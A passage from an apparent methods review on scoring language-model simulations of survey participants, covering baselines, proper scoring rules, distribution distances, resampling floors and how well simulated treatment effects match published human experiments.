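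The comparison is in one way unfair to the language models, because the baseline uses human answers to the question it predicts, and somebody simulating a new experiment has none. Ahn and colleagues mention another research team that left out such baselines for this reason. GPT-4.1 had to estimate the typical answers and did fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between its average answers and the human averages across 133 Megastudy questions. A model that loses to the baseline can therefore still be useful. But an accuracy of 76 is no evidence that the model can tell one person from another, because a predictor that treats everyone alike gets 77.

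The same point explains why two research teams reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of simulation. Toubia and colleagues, who built Twin-2K-500, compared their simulated participants' accuracy with how accurately people reproduced their own earlier answers, and the simulations looked good. In the reconstruction by Ahn and colleagues, the model reaches 89.0% of the human accuracy, but the item-mean baseline reaches 92.6%. Peng and colleagues, who ran the Megastudy, instead computed a correlation across people for each question. Knowing the average answer does not raise this correlation, which averaged about 0.2.

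### How much of a person's answer is predictable

De-meaned R², which gives no credit for knowing a question's average answer, ranges from 1.8% to 10.8% across the four datasets. These figures are small, but no predictor could reach 100% because people are inconsistent.

Twin-2K-500 shows how inconsistent they are. Participants answered 49 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues treat each deviation from the item mean as the sum of a stable signal, which appears both times, and noise, which does not. The two answers then have only the stable part in common, so their correlation is

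r = variance of stable signal / (variance of stable signal + variance of noise)

The correlation was 0.612, so about 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable. That is the highest de-meaned R² any predictor could achieve on these questions. The model's 5.28% is about 9% of that ceiling, so most of the variance it missed was predictable in principle.

The stable signal has two parts. What Ahn and colleagues call the person signal is a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others to almost everything. The person-by-item signal is the rest of the stable signal, a person's lasting reaction to a particular question, such as a liking for jazz or a dislike of cilantro. The person signal makes up 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points, and the person-by-item signal makes up 54.8.

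GPT-4.1-mini recovered roughly a third of the person signal and a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 88% and 58%, respectively. On ten questions about whether participants supported certain policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, but on 29 questions unrelated to those policies it recovered 0.4 of 49.7.

A persona that describes someone's politics, personality and finances is useful for predicting their view of a tax but provides very little information about how they'll react to an unrelated question. The results fit that explanation, although Ahn and colleagues note that the model might also fail to use information in the persona. The model certainly left some information unused, because a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, reached a de-meaned R² of 15.35% on Twin-2K-500 from the same records, compared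 with the model's 5.28%. The gap overstates the model's failure, since the regression also used other people's answers to the target questions.

More detail in the persona helped to a limited extent. On the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² was 0.10% with no persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a long record of the person's earlier survey answers. With the long record, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached only 2.19% and 2.81%.

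De-meaned R² still favors answers that vary too little. If personas account for a quarter of the variance in human answers, as in the headline experiment, a model that always gives each persona's true average answer has a de-meaned R² of 25%. A perfect simulation, which draws from the true distribution for each persona, has the right spread, but its random variation is unrelated to the real person's. Its correlation with the human answers is therefore 0.25, and its de-meaned R² is 0.25², or about 6%. Even real people would be penalized this way. Twin-2K-500 participants used as predictors of themselves would score about 0.612², or 37%, far below the 61.2% ceiling.

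Changing GPT-4.1's temperature from the default to zero, which removes the randomness from its answers, raised its de-meaned R² on the Megastudy from 3.05% to 4.44%. Ahn and colleagues also ran the retrained Qwen at temperature zero to keep sampling noise from lowering its score.

### Spread ratios and the ANES exception

That choice probably helps explain the spread ratio of 0.49 for SocSci210, which seems to conflict with the nearly perfect spread Kolluri and colleagues report for their retrained Llama. They ran their models at temperature 0.6. They also trained that Llama to reproduce the human answers, whereas the Qwen version was trained to prefer a person's real answer over a wrong one.

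Simulated answers varied less than human answers on 95% of the Megastudy questions, 92% of the SocSci210 outcomes and 84% of the Twin-2K-500 questions. If the simulated means were correct but the spread was 0.49 times the human spread, a t-statistic would be about twice as large as it should be.

ANES is a weak exception. Its median spread ratio was 0.99, but that figure comes from only four questions, on patriotism, party identification, interest in politics and ideology, and the spread was too small on two of them. The ratio may be close to 1 because GPT-3 was a base model, not an instruction-tuned one. The subject matter may also have helped, since real political differences between personas can produce a lot of variation without any randomness in the answers. De-meaned R² was 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification, but 5% for political interest and 0.05% for patriotism. Ahn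 and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

The item-mean baseline still beat GPT-3 on ANES, 76.6 to 75.3. Consistent with the proofs above, having the right amount of variation did not raise GPT-3's individual accuracy.

### Scoring the whole forecast

Individual accuracy and a realistic spread of answers conflict only because the score compares one simulated answer with one human answer. A model can instead give a probability for every possible answer, and a researcher can score those probabilities against the person's answer.

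Weather forecasters met this problem long ago. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day, so meteorologists needed a penalty that a forecaster could not reduce by reporting something other than their honest estimate. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general definition. Let S(P, r) be the penalty for the forecast P when the answer turns out to be r, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when answers really follow the distribution Q. The scoring rule is proper if

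S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every forecast P

and strictly proper if only the true distribution, P = Q, achieves the minimum. The average error behind individual accuracy fails this test. For the ten men it is 0.92 for the true distribution and 0.80 for a constant 1.

The ranked probability score is a strictly proper rule that suits rating scales. Waghmare and Ziegel describe its general version for any numerical outcome, which has the form

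score(P, r) = E|X − r| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast P. The first term is the average error that accuracy uses. The second subtracts half of the forecast's own expected spread, meaning the average distance between two draws from it. For the ten men, the average scores are

true distribution: 0.92 − ½ × 0.92 = 0.46

always 1: 0.80 − 0 = 0.80

Lower scores are better, so the true distribution now clearly does best. A forecast that puts all its probability on one answer has no spread, so its score is its absolute error. Individual accuracy is therefore the ranked probability score of a model that makes such a forecast for every person.

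On a numbered scale, the same score is the sum, over the scale points, of the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and the person's answer, coded as 1 if the answer is at or below that point and 0 otherwise. This form shows how much a wrong forecast adds to the average score. Among the ten men, 50% answer 0 and 70% answer 1 or less. A forecast that everyone answers 1 puts these shares at 0% and 100%. The squared gaps are 0.25 and 0.09, and their sum, 0.34, is the difference between that forecast's average score, 0.80, and the 0.46 that the men's true distribution would score. A forecast that gives each answer a one-third chance is also wrong but much closer to the truth, and it scores 0.49.

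A proper score also improves when a model has accurate information about individuals. Suppose the five men who answered 0 all had secure jobs and the other five did not. A model could use this to predict 0 with certainty for the men with secure jobs, and a 40% chance of 1 and a 60% chance of 2 for the others. Its average score would fall from 0.46 to 0.12. The pooled distribution of predicted answers would be the same as before, so comparing pooled distributions would not show the improvement.

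Kolluri and colleagues compare pooled distributions because too few participants share any one profile to show how people with that profile answer. A proper score needs only one answer from each person, because the noise in individual answers averages out over a large sample. It measures how good the forecasts are on average, but not how good the forecast is for one rare profile.

Proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. For the ten men, the ranked probability score is the same for "always 0" and "always 1". The Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probability of each answer and ignores the order of the scale, is 1.0 for "always 0", 1.6 for "always 1" and 0.62 for the true distribution. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual answer. It is infinite for both constant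 forecasts, because each rules out answers that some of the men gave. The ranked probability score is usually the sensible choice on a rating scale, where 2 is a worse guess than 1 for someone who answered 0.

Researchers can get a forecast by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens, by asking the model to state a distribution, or by simulating the same person many times. Simulating the person 20 times with a perfect model gives an expected score 5% worse than using the exact probabilities, because 20 draws are a small sample. The approach also works for outcomes other than ratings. For example, *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) uses the continuous version of the score to compare predicted and real product demand.

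### Language models against other people's answers

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, applied the ranked probability score to decision models, a new kind of system that returns the probabilities a proper score needs, one for each point on a rating scale, and writes no text. Their data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The researchers gave 14 decision models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each with eleven facts such as age, education, position and length of service.

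The reference forecast uses the answer frequencies of the other 163 employees. If 30% of them chose 4 on a question, the forecast gives everyone a 30% chance of choosing 4. It serves the same purpose as the item-mean baseline but has a realistic spread.

| Forecast | Score relative to other people's answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the profile facts | 1.0% better |
| 14 decision models, full probabilities | 6% to 55% worse (median 20%) |
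| Equal probability for every answer | 42% worse |
| 14 decision models, rounded to one answer | 48% to 105% worse |
| 31 text-generating models, up to 20 answers per person | 41% to 104% worse (median 57%) |
| Text-generating models, one answer per person | 78% worse (median) |

None of the decision models beat the reference. The best, Clef, was 6% worse, and the decision version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was 22% worse. Rounding each forecast to a single answer made every model far worse, because it discarded the forecast's spread.

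The regression, trained on 163 real people, improved on the reference by only 1.0%, which shows that there was little to gain from the profiles. An employee's age, education and position are weak predictors of whether they feel engaged at work, so a model that draws strong conclusions from those facts will usually be wrong.

To find where the decision models went wrong, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also replaced each employee's forecast with the model's average over all 100 profiles, which removed anything specific to the person. The result was still 7% to 51% worse than the reference, about as bad as the individual forecasts. Most of the error therefore came from the models' forecasts for the workforce as a whole. When the researchers mixed each forecast with the reference, the best mixture gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25%, and it scored between 0.5% worse and 0.9% better than the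 reference alone.

Text-generating models had a different fault, in that their forecasts were much too narrow. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used repeated answers to the same profiles, with 26 to 30 people per model, and treated the answers for each person as a forecast. The median entropy of these forecasts, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.32, against 1.36 for the reference. This is equivalent to choosing among about 1.4 equally likely answers instead of 3.9. For all 31 models, the pooled simulated answers of everyone on the panel predicted a person better than the answers simulated for that person, by a median of 27 percentage points. Using only 20 answers explains little of this gap, since replacing a decision model's probabilities with 20 draws from them worsened the forecasts by a median of 5 points.

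The 31 models came from an earlier audit by the same researchers. The researchers collected only single answers from eleven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so they could not score those models' forecasts in the same way. The newer models' answers varied less, with a median spread ratio of 0.46 compared with 0.56 for the older ones. The comparison was exploratory, and the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, but it gives no sign that the problem is going away in newer models.

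This is one survey from one country, without experimental conditions, and profiles might be more informative on political questions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a similar gap on broader questions. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries, against baselines that learned from real people how demographics relate to answers. On the American questions, the language models at best tied with a lookup table of the most common answer for each demographic group. On the international questions, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

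Counting only exact matches could have made the models look worse than they were, so Chen and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses and asked the models for a full distribution. The models still did worse than the baseline, and under proper scores they gave the person's real answer a lower probability.

A proper score for one question also doesn't measure how a person's answers to different questions are related. Wu and Xiao (2026) studied this in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, using Jev, one of the decision models, and pairs of yes/no questions from American surveys. When they gave Jev a person's real answer to one question, such as whether the person had a savings account, its Brier score for related questions improved on average in three sets of questions. The simulated associations between answers were still too strong in some cases and too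 weak in others.

In another set, the extra information made the forecasts worse. When told that a man described himself as having traditional values, Jev gave a 16% chance that he would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but 56% of such men in the survey did. If an analysis depends on how two answers are related, a researcher can score the pair as a single outcome with four possible values, as Wu and Xiao did. However, the pair's score can improve mostly because the predicted shares for each answer are more accurate, so the association still needs to be compared separately with the human data.

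## Measuring how far simulated answers are from the human distribution

Proper scores rate forecasts person by person. A researcher who wants simulated answers for a t-test can instead compare all the answers people gave under a condition with all the answers the model gave under the same condition.

Kolluri and colleagues group answers by outcome and condition, keeping human and simulated answers separate. They convert both sets to a 0-to-1 scale and compute one distance between them for each group. As they do for accuracy, they average within each study and then across studies, so every study counts equally regardless of how many groups it has.

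The rescaling can go wrong in small groups, because Kolluri and colleagues take the lowest and highest answers from each group's human data. Suppose answers on a 1-to-7 scale range from 1 to 6 in the control group and from 1 to 7 in the treatment group. An answer of 4 becomes 0.6 in the control group and 0.5 in the treatment group. Using the printed ends of the scale for every condition avoids this.

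### The Wasserstein distance

On a scale with K points, the rescaled Wasserstein distance is

W = Σ |F_human(k) − F_sim(k)| / (K − 1)

where F(k) is the share of answers at or below point k, and the sum runs over the scale points. If 30% of people answer 2 or less but only 10% of simulated participants do, then a fifth of the simulated answers must cross the step between 2 and 3 to match. Adding up the crossings at every step gives the average distance that answers have to move, and dividing by K − 1 puts it on the 0-to-1 scale.

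Here is the calculation for a five-point scale on which the model bunches its answers in the middle.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Simulated share | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Human share at or below | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Simulated share at or below | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

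The gaps add up to 0.60, so answers have to move an average of 0.60 scale points, and W is 0.60 / 4 = 0.15. Some researchers skip the division. The formula in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) would give 0.60 for the same answers, so distances from different papers are comparable only if they are scaled the same way.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, prefer this distance for ordered answers because, like the ranked probability score, it penalises small misses less than large ones.

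Both means in the example are 3. The human spread is 1.10 and the simulated spread is 0.45, so the spread ratio is 0.41. If the means were also correct and the spread equally reduced in both conditions of an experiment, t would be about 2.4 times too large. The distance of 0.15 isn't enough to identify this problem, because a model with the right spread whose answers were all 0.6 of a point too high would also score 0.15. That model would get t exactly right if its error were the same in every condition. So the spread ratio and the two means need to appear next to the distance.

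The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the two means, and it equals that difference when all the answers have to move in the same direction. For the squared version of the distance, which averages squared movements, there is an exact breakdown:

squared distance = (difference in means)² + (difference in spreads)² + remainder due to shape

In the example, measured in scale points, the squared distance is 0.60 = 0 + 0.42 + 0.18. Spread accounts for 70% of it and shape for the other 30%.

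*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) makes a rougher version of this split for nine experiments in which people ordered stock, bid in auctions or forecast demand. For Llama 3.3 70B, differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four experiments, while the wrong average was the main problem in two. In one of those four, people's orders for a high-profit product covered a wide range, but four strong models put nearly all of theirs on a few values.

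### Distances for answers without an order

The Wasserstein distance (W) makes no sense for answers that have no natural order, because it depends on the order in which they are listed. Suppose 50% of people choose brand A, 30% brand B and 20% brand C, while a model's shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. W is 0.20 if the brands are listed in that order, but 0.10 if brand C is listed second.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same result in any order. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q) / 2:

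JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P / Q), compares P with Q directly and has the same weakness as the logarithmic score. In the five-point example it is infinite, because no simulated participant answers 1 or 5, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.17.

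Total variation distance discards useful information on a rating scale because it ignores the order of the answers. If everybody answers 1 on a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 7 both get the worst possible score of 1. Their Wasserstein distances, divided by the scale's range of 6, are 0.17 and 1.

The choice of measure can also change whether simulated answers appear close to human ones. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models' answers to a survey of security experts looked close to the experts' answers by Jensen-Shannon divergence but far from them by a chi-square measure. The models put too much probability on options that the experts rarely chose. The usual chi-square formula divides each squared gap by the human share, so such errors increase it sharply. If 1% of people and 10% of simulated participants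 choose an option, and everyone else chooses the alternative, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.03, but chi-square is 0.82.

Some researchers need to compare answers to several questions at once. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses the energy distance for this:

energy distance = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are the answers of two randomly drawn people, and Y and Y′ are the answers of two simulated participants. With several questions, each of these is a list of answers, and the bars denote the distance between two lists. The energy distance is zero only if the simulated participants match people on how often each combination of answers occurs, as well as on the answers to each question. For a single question, half the energy distance is the sum of squared gaps between the two cumulative distributions, which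 is also how much worse a wrong forecast scores on average than the true one under the ranked probability score.

### Reference points

Whether 0.15 is good depends on how simpler predictors score on the same answers. In the five-point example, with 200 people in the group, we can calculate four reference points.

| Prediction | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Another 200 answers resampled from the human ones | 0.02 |
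| Uniform guess (20% for each answer) | 0.10 |
| The simulated answers | 0.15 |
| Everyone gives the human average, 3 | 0.20 |

The model did worse than a uniform guess, even though it got the mean exactly right and the most common answer too.

*SimBench* builds the uniform guess into its score. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the shares, and reports

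100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guess's distance)

so that 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing. The five-point example would score −100, because the model's total variation distance is 0.4 and the uniform guess's is 0.2. To avoid dividing by zero when people really do split evenly, the benchmark replaces the second distance with its average over the dataset. Of the 45 models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.80, and ten scored below zero.

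A uniform guess is easy to beat on questions where people mostly agree. A baseline that puts all its probability on the mean human answer shows how much of a good score comes from matching the average alone. Its Wasserstein distance from the human distribution is the average distance of people's answers from their mean, so it scores badly on questions where people disagree.

The pooled baseline is harder to beat. It pools the human answers from all conditions and uses that distribution for each one, so its spread and shape are realistic but its treatment effect is zero. Like the item-mean baseline, it has the advantage of using human answers. When an experiment's treatments have small effects, the human answers are nearly the same in every condition, so this baseline will be very close to them.

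The resampling floor is how far apart two sets of answers will be through chance alone. To estimate it, a researcher draws n answers at random, with replacement, from the n human answers in a group, measures the distance between this new set and the original, and repeats this many times. The average comes out at about

floor ≈ 0.8 × Σ √(F(k) × (1 − F(k)) / n) / (K − 1)

which shrinks with the square root of n. For 200 answers spread evenly over five options it is 0.025.

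The human benchmark has to use groups of the right size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, scored one part of its human sample against the rest and used the result, about 0.83 on a combined quality score, as a ceiling for the models. The held-out part had only 53 people, while each set of simulated answers had 100, so the human comparison was noisier and the ceiling probably too low. The study of latent-predisposition personas compares two separate human samples of the same size. Zhang and colleagues used data that different laboratories had collected for the same experiment, so their human benchmark also includes real differences between laboratories.

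### A floor that looks too high

Kolluri and colleagues call their floor "Empirical Best". They drew 100 resampled datasets, measured each one's distance from the full original, and took the average. Over their 40 test studies, the average was 0.125, compared with 0.203 for a uniform guess and 0.151 for their best model. The model therefore closes two-thirds of the gap between a uniform guess and a fresh sample of people, and Kolluri and colleagues conclude that it comes close to the human distributions.

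The floor of 0.125 is hard to reconcile with the size of the dataset, which has 2.9 million answers in 5,998 groups, or about 480 per group. With 480 answers, the formula gives a floor of 0.016 when answers are spread evenly over five options. The highest possible floor on a 0-to-1 scale comes from a yes/no question that splits people evenly, and even that is only 0.018. A floor of 0.125 would require groups of about ten people on such a question, or about eight on the five-point scale.

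Suh and colleagues used almost the same procedure on American opinion surveys and got floors of 0.031 and 0.033 for their two sets of questions. Their uniform guesses scored 0.178 and 0.208, close to Kolluri and colleagues' figure, so the scales seem comparable. The floor was high only for groups with very few respondents. On one set of questions, it ranged from 0.012 for white Americans to 0.089 for Muslims, who made up 0.7% of respondents in one wave of the survey. On the other set, the highest floor was 0.095, for Hindus. All of these floors are below 0.125.

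Small groups could explain part of the discrepancy, because every study has equal weight and a study that randomises people among dozens of slightly different texts may have only a few readers for each. But groups of ten cannot be typical, since the median study has about 1,950 participants and the average study has fewer than six conditions. Kolluri and colleagues may instead have drawn far fewer answers per resample than there were people in the group, or run the test on a small subset of participants. If they used a small subset, the floor would be correct for that test, but much of each model's distance would also be sampling noise. Their data and code are public, so readers can check how they ran the test.

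Some of their models scored below the floor, which is a second sign of a problem. When they trained Llama on some conditions of a study and tested it on others, its distance was 0.077, or 0.063 if it also learned to write out reasoning, while the floor for that test was 0.090. A perfect simulation should average about 0.127, which is √2 times the floor, because both its answers and the human ones contain sampling noise. Even a forecast that stated the true population shares, with no sampling noise of its own, would average about 0.090. They nevertheless read the scores below the floor as agreement as close as another human sample would show.

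A model could beat the floor only by using information about the particular people in the sample. This is possible to a limited extent, since in some studies each person answered under several conditions and the model may have been trained on the same people's other answers. But it seems more likely that the floor is too high for the groups on which the models were scored. If the true floor for the 40 test studies is about 0.02, the best model has covered 28% of the distance from a uniform guess to the floor, not two-thirds.

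The percentage gains that Kolluri and colleagues report differ between versions of their paper, though they don't depend on the floor. The preprint, which is the source of the scores above, gives a 26% improvement over the untrained Qwen and 13% over GPT-4o. The abstract of the conference version gives 36% and 15%.

### Noodles: one experiment with every baseline

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, compared language models with all the baselines except a resampling floor. Their human data came from an unpublished experiment on instant noodles that their group ran in South Korea in 2010, so the results are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

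The 52 participants, aged 20 to 29, imagined shopping for a week's groceries. Each saw 12 conditions, and in each condition only one of three noodle brands (Shin, Samyang or Jin) had a promotion. There were four promotions: a 35% coupon, buy two and get one free, a free gift, and a prize draw. Participants said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand they would choose, and how many packs they would buy.

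Ten models then answered as the same 52 people. Each persona included the person's age, income, household size and weekly noodle consumption, and the prompt also gave the percentage of their preference that the person had assigned to each of the three brands before the promotions. Moon and colleagues ran each combination of person and condition five times, which gave 3,120 answers per model for each version of the prompt. They measured the distance between simulated and human answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the decision to buy and the choice of brand, and with the Wasserstein distance, in packs, for quantity. Lower is better in every column.

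| Prediction | Buys or not | Brand | Packs bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.641 |
| Best model | 0.003 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.014 (Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters) | 1.467 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.024 | 0.075 | 1.968 |
| Right average, no spread | 0.000 | 0.216 | 2.665 |
| Uniform guess | 0.209 | 0.109 | 4.623 |

Brand has no average, so the fourth row assigns everyone the most popular brand in that condition. The row's perfect score for buying or not is guaranteed, because the average of a yes/no answer determines its whole distribution.

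The decision to buy shows why the uniform guess is a poor standard on its own. Every model beat it easily, but people bought noodles about 95% of the time in this experiment, so a model that always answered yes was nearly right. Four models did that. None did better than the pooled baseline.

For brand, five of the ten models beat all the baselines, and the best model's predicted shares had a correlation of 0.957 with the human shares across brands and conditions. Moon and colleagues suggest that the link between a promotion and a brand was clear from the prompt and matched ordinary consumer behaviour. The prompt also contained each person's brand preferences, so a model only had to work out when a promotion would outweigh a stated preference, which is much easier than the task in most experiments.

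For packs bought, every model was more than twice as far from the human distribution as the pooled baseline, whose distance was 0.641. Gemini's distance was 1.467 (95% confidence interval 1.251 to 1.698). Moon and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in the spread of the models' answers, and write that all the models fall between the pooled baseline and the prediction with no spread. But in their own results, GPT-4.1-nano (2.977) and a small Llama-based model (3.155) are worse than the prediction with no spread.

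Their other measure, the error in the average number of packs, makes the explanation less certain. Gemini's average was off by 1.425 packs, and its distance was 1.467. The distance can never be smaller than the error in the mean, so the wrong average alone implies a distance of at least 1.425. Too little spread may have contributed to that error, because leaving out people who buy many packs lowers both the average and the spread. Collapse with a roughly correct mean fits only one model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, which had a mean error of 0.726 and a distance of 1.810. For Llama 3.2, the published mean error (2.098) is larger than the distance (1.669). This is impossible for a single set of answers, so the two columns probably average over different prompts or groups.

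Moon and colleagues warn that checking only means can mislead. They say a researcher who did this for quantity would think the models had done well. But the pooled baseline's mean error was 0.582 packs, lower than any model's, so a researcher who compared the means with that baseline would have seen the problem without looking at the distributions.

The pooled baseline had an advantage because it used answers from the same 52 people and because the promotions changed how much people bought only modestly, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge. It would do much worse in an experiment with large effects. Its distance from the human distribution is less than half of Gemini's, but it predicts that no promotion has any effect, so it can't help identify which one sells the most noodles. Gemini can help with that, since its average quantities had a correlation of 0.768 with the human averages over the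 12 conditions.

### What a good average distance can hide

The same thing can happen in an experiment with two conditions. Suppose people average 0.50 in the control group and 0.55 in the treatment group on the 0-to-1 scale, and two simulations have the right spread and shape but the wrong averages. The table compares them with the pooled baseline.

| | Control mean | Treatment mean | Average distance | Treatment effect |
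|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.55 | | +0.05 |
| Pooled baseline | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0 |
| First simulation | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Second simulation | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.10 | +0.05 |

The first simulation gets the direction of the effect wrong, even though its distances of 0.02 and 0.04 are about as small as sampling noise in groups of 200. The second gets the treatment effect exactly right, but its average distance is more than three times as large. It is the only useful prediction of the three, yet it ranks last by distance.

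There is a limit to how far the effect can be off. Each simulated mean can differ from the human mean by at most the distance for that condition, so

error in treatment effect ≤ distance in control group + distance in treatment group

The simulation is certain to get the direction of the effect right only if the distances in the two conditions add up to less than the human effect. In the studies that Kolluri and colleagues tested, the human spread was 0.192 on the 0-to-1 scale, so an effect of d = 0.2 is a difference of about 0.04. Their best model's distance of 0.151 in each condition would allow an error of up to 0.30 in the effect. Even two perfect simulated groups of 200 people would typically have distances that add up to more than 0.04. A small distance therefore doesn't show that a simulation reproduces an effect of ordinary size, and the researcher has to compare the simulated and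 human effects directly.

### Numbers to report together

For each outcome and condition, a useful report gives the number of people, the human and simulated means, the spread ratio, and the distance. The distance should be Wasserstein for ordered answers, with the scaling stated, and Jensen-Shannon for unordered ones. For comparison, the report should include the resampling floor for groups of that size and the scores of a uniform guess, a prediction with the right average and no spread, and the pooled baseline. It should then give the human and simulated treatment effects in scale points, with their signs.

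Averages over many studies are convenient for choosing between models, but they should be reported with the number of groups in which a model beat the pooled baseline. A model that does very well in half the groups and very badly in the other half can have the same average as one that does moderately well in all of them. In Moon and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 almost tied with the pooled baseline on brand, at 0.075 against 0.074, but the confidence interval for its average over the 12 conditions was 0.029 to 0.134.

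## Checking a model against experiments already run on people

Researchers can test a model directly against published experiments on people, of which there are thousands. They can give the model the materials from a study, collect answers from simulated participants, and compare the simulated treatment effect with the human one.

In most of these comparisons the simulated effects are too large, but what that means depends on which measure the researchers compared. If the effect is in scale points, the average answers must have shifted too much between conditions. If it is a d, t or F, the answers may instead have varied too little, since all three divide by the spread.

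### Seventy survey experiments

The strongest evidence for the method comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, who published it in *Nature* in July 2026. They built an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, committing to a design and analysis before collecting data. Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer as members of a representative sample under each condition, then compared the answers across conditions to predict each treatment effect.

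*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review by Hou and Wang (2026), reports a correlation of 0.85 between the effects the model predicted and the real effects. The model's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people asked to predict the same results. Steve Bickley notes in a commentary that combining these predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

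GPT-4 predicted the size of the effects much less accurately. Hou and Wang give a calibration slope of 0.56, the slope of a line that predicts the real effects from the simulated ones. When GPT-4 predicts an effect of 10 points, the real effect is on average about 5.6, so its predictions are about 1.8 times as large as the real effects. Together with the correlation of 0.85, this slope implies that the standard deviation of GPT-4's predictions is about 1.5 times that of the real effects (0.85 / 0.56).

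The model's average answers moved too far. Too little spread cannot cause this error directly, because the difference between two averages does not depend on the spread, but the two faults can share a cause. Suppose 55% of the control group answer 4 and 45% answer 5, and the treatment reverses these shares. The human average rises from 4.45 to 4.55, an effect of 0.1. A model that always gives each group's most common answer moves from 4 to 5, an effect ten times as large. If the treatment had instead raised the share answering 5 from 35% to 45%, the same model would have shown no effect. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-4, but a model that concentrates its answers can overstate or understate an effect.

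The overestimation is also uneven. Hou and Wang reanalysed paired human and GPT-4 effects from text-based survey experiments and found that GPT-4's effect was larger in absolute value in only 52.9% of cases. That share is compatible with a slope of 0.56 if GPT-4's overestimates are large. Sampling error in the human data also lowers the share, because a treatment with no true effect will still show a small one in any finite sample, and GPT-4's effect counts as too large only if it exceeds that.

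Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments on the same outcome. The correlations were lower across these 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Predicting megastudy results is closer to choosing between ten versions of a message. A correlation across 70 different experiments partly reflects a model's ability to predict which kinds of treatment work better, and that ability is little help when all the candidates are of the same kind.

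### Against a prediction of no effect

A correlation of 0.85 does not show how many individual effects the model got right. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) checks this on the GPT-4 predictions that Ashokkumar and colleagues released, using 156 contrasts between conditions, from 51 of the experiments, for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. It applies an equivalence test, which asks whether the error is small enough to ignore, with enough data to be confident of that:

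|E| + 1.645 × SE < 0.20

E is the predicted effect minus the human effect, SE is the standard error of that difference, and both are in units of the human spread. The limit of 0.20 is Cohen's convention for a small effect.

The same test can be applied to a forecaster who predicts zero effect for every treatment, as the pooled baseline does. Many real effects in survey experiments are small, so this forecaster is often nearly right. If the human effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06, the left side is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the prediction of zero passes.

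GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 contrasts, or 37%. The prediction of zero passed on 46%. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of how the passes overlap:

| | Zero passes | Zero fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | about 30 | about 68 | 98 |
| Total | about 72 | about 84 | 156 |

72% of GPT-4's passes (95% confidence interval 56% to 86%) were on contrasts where a prediction of zero would also have passed. Shrinking GPT-4's predictions to correct for the calibration slope did not change that share much. The evidence that GPT-4 can predict the size of an effect is the 16 contrasts in the top row where only GPT-4 passed.

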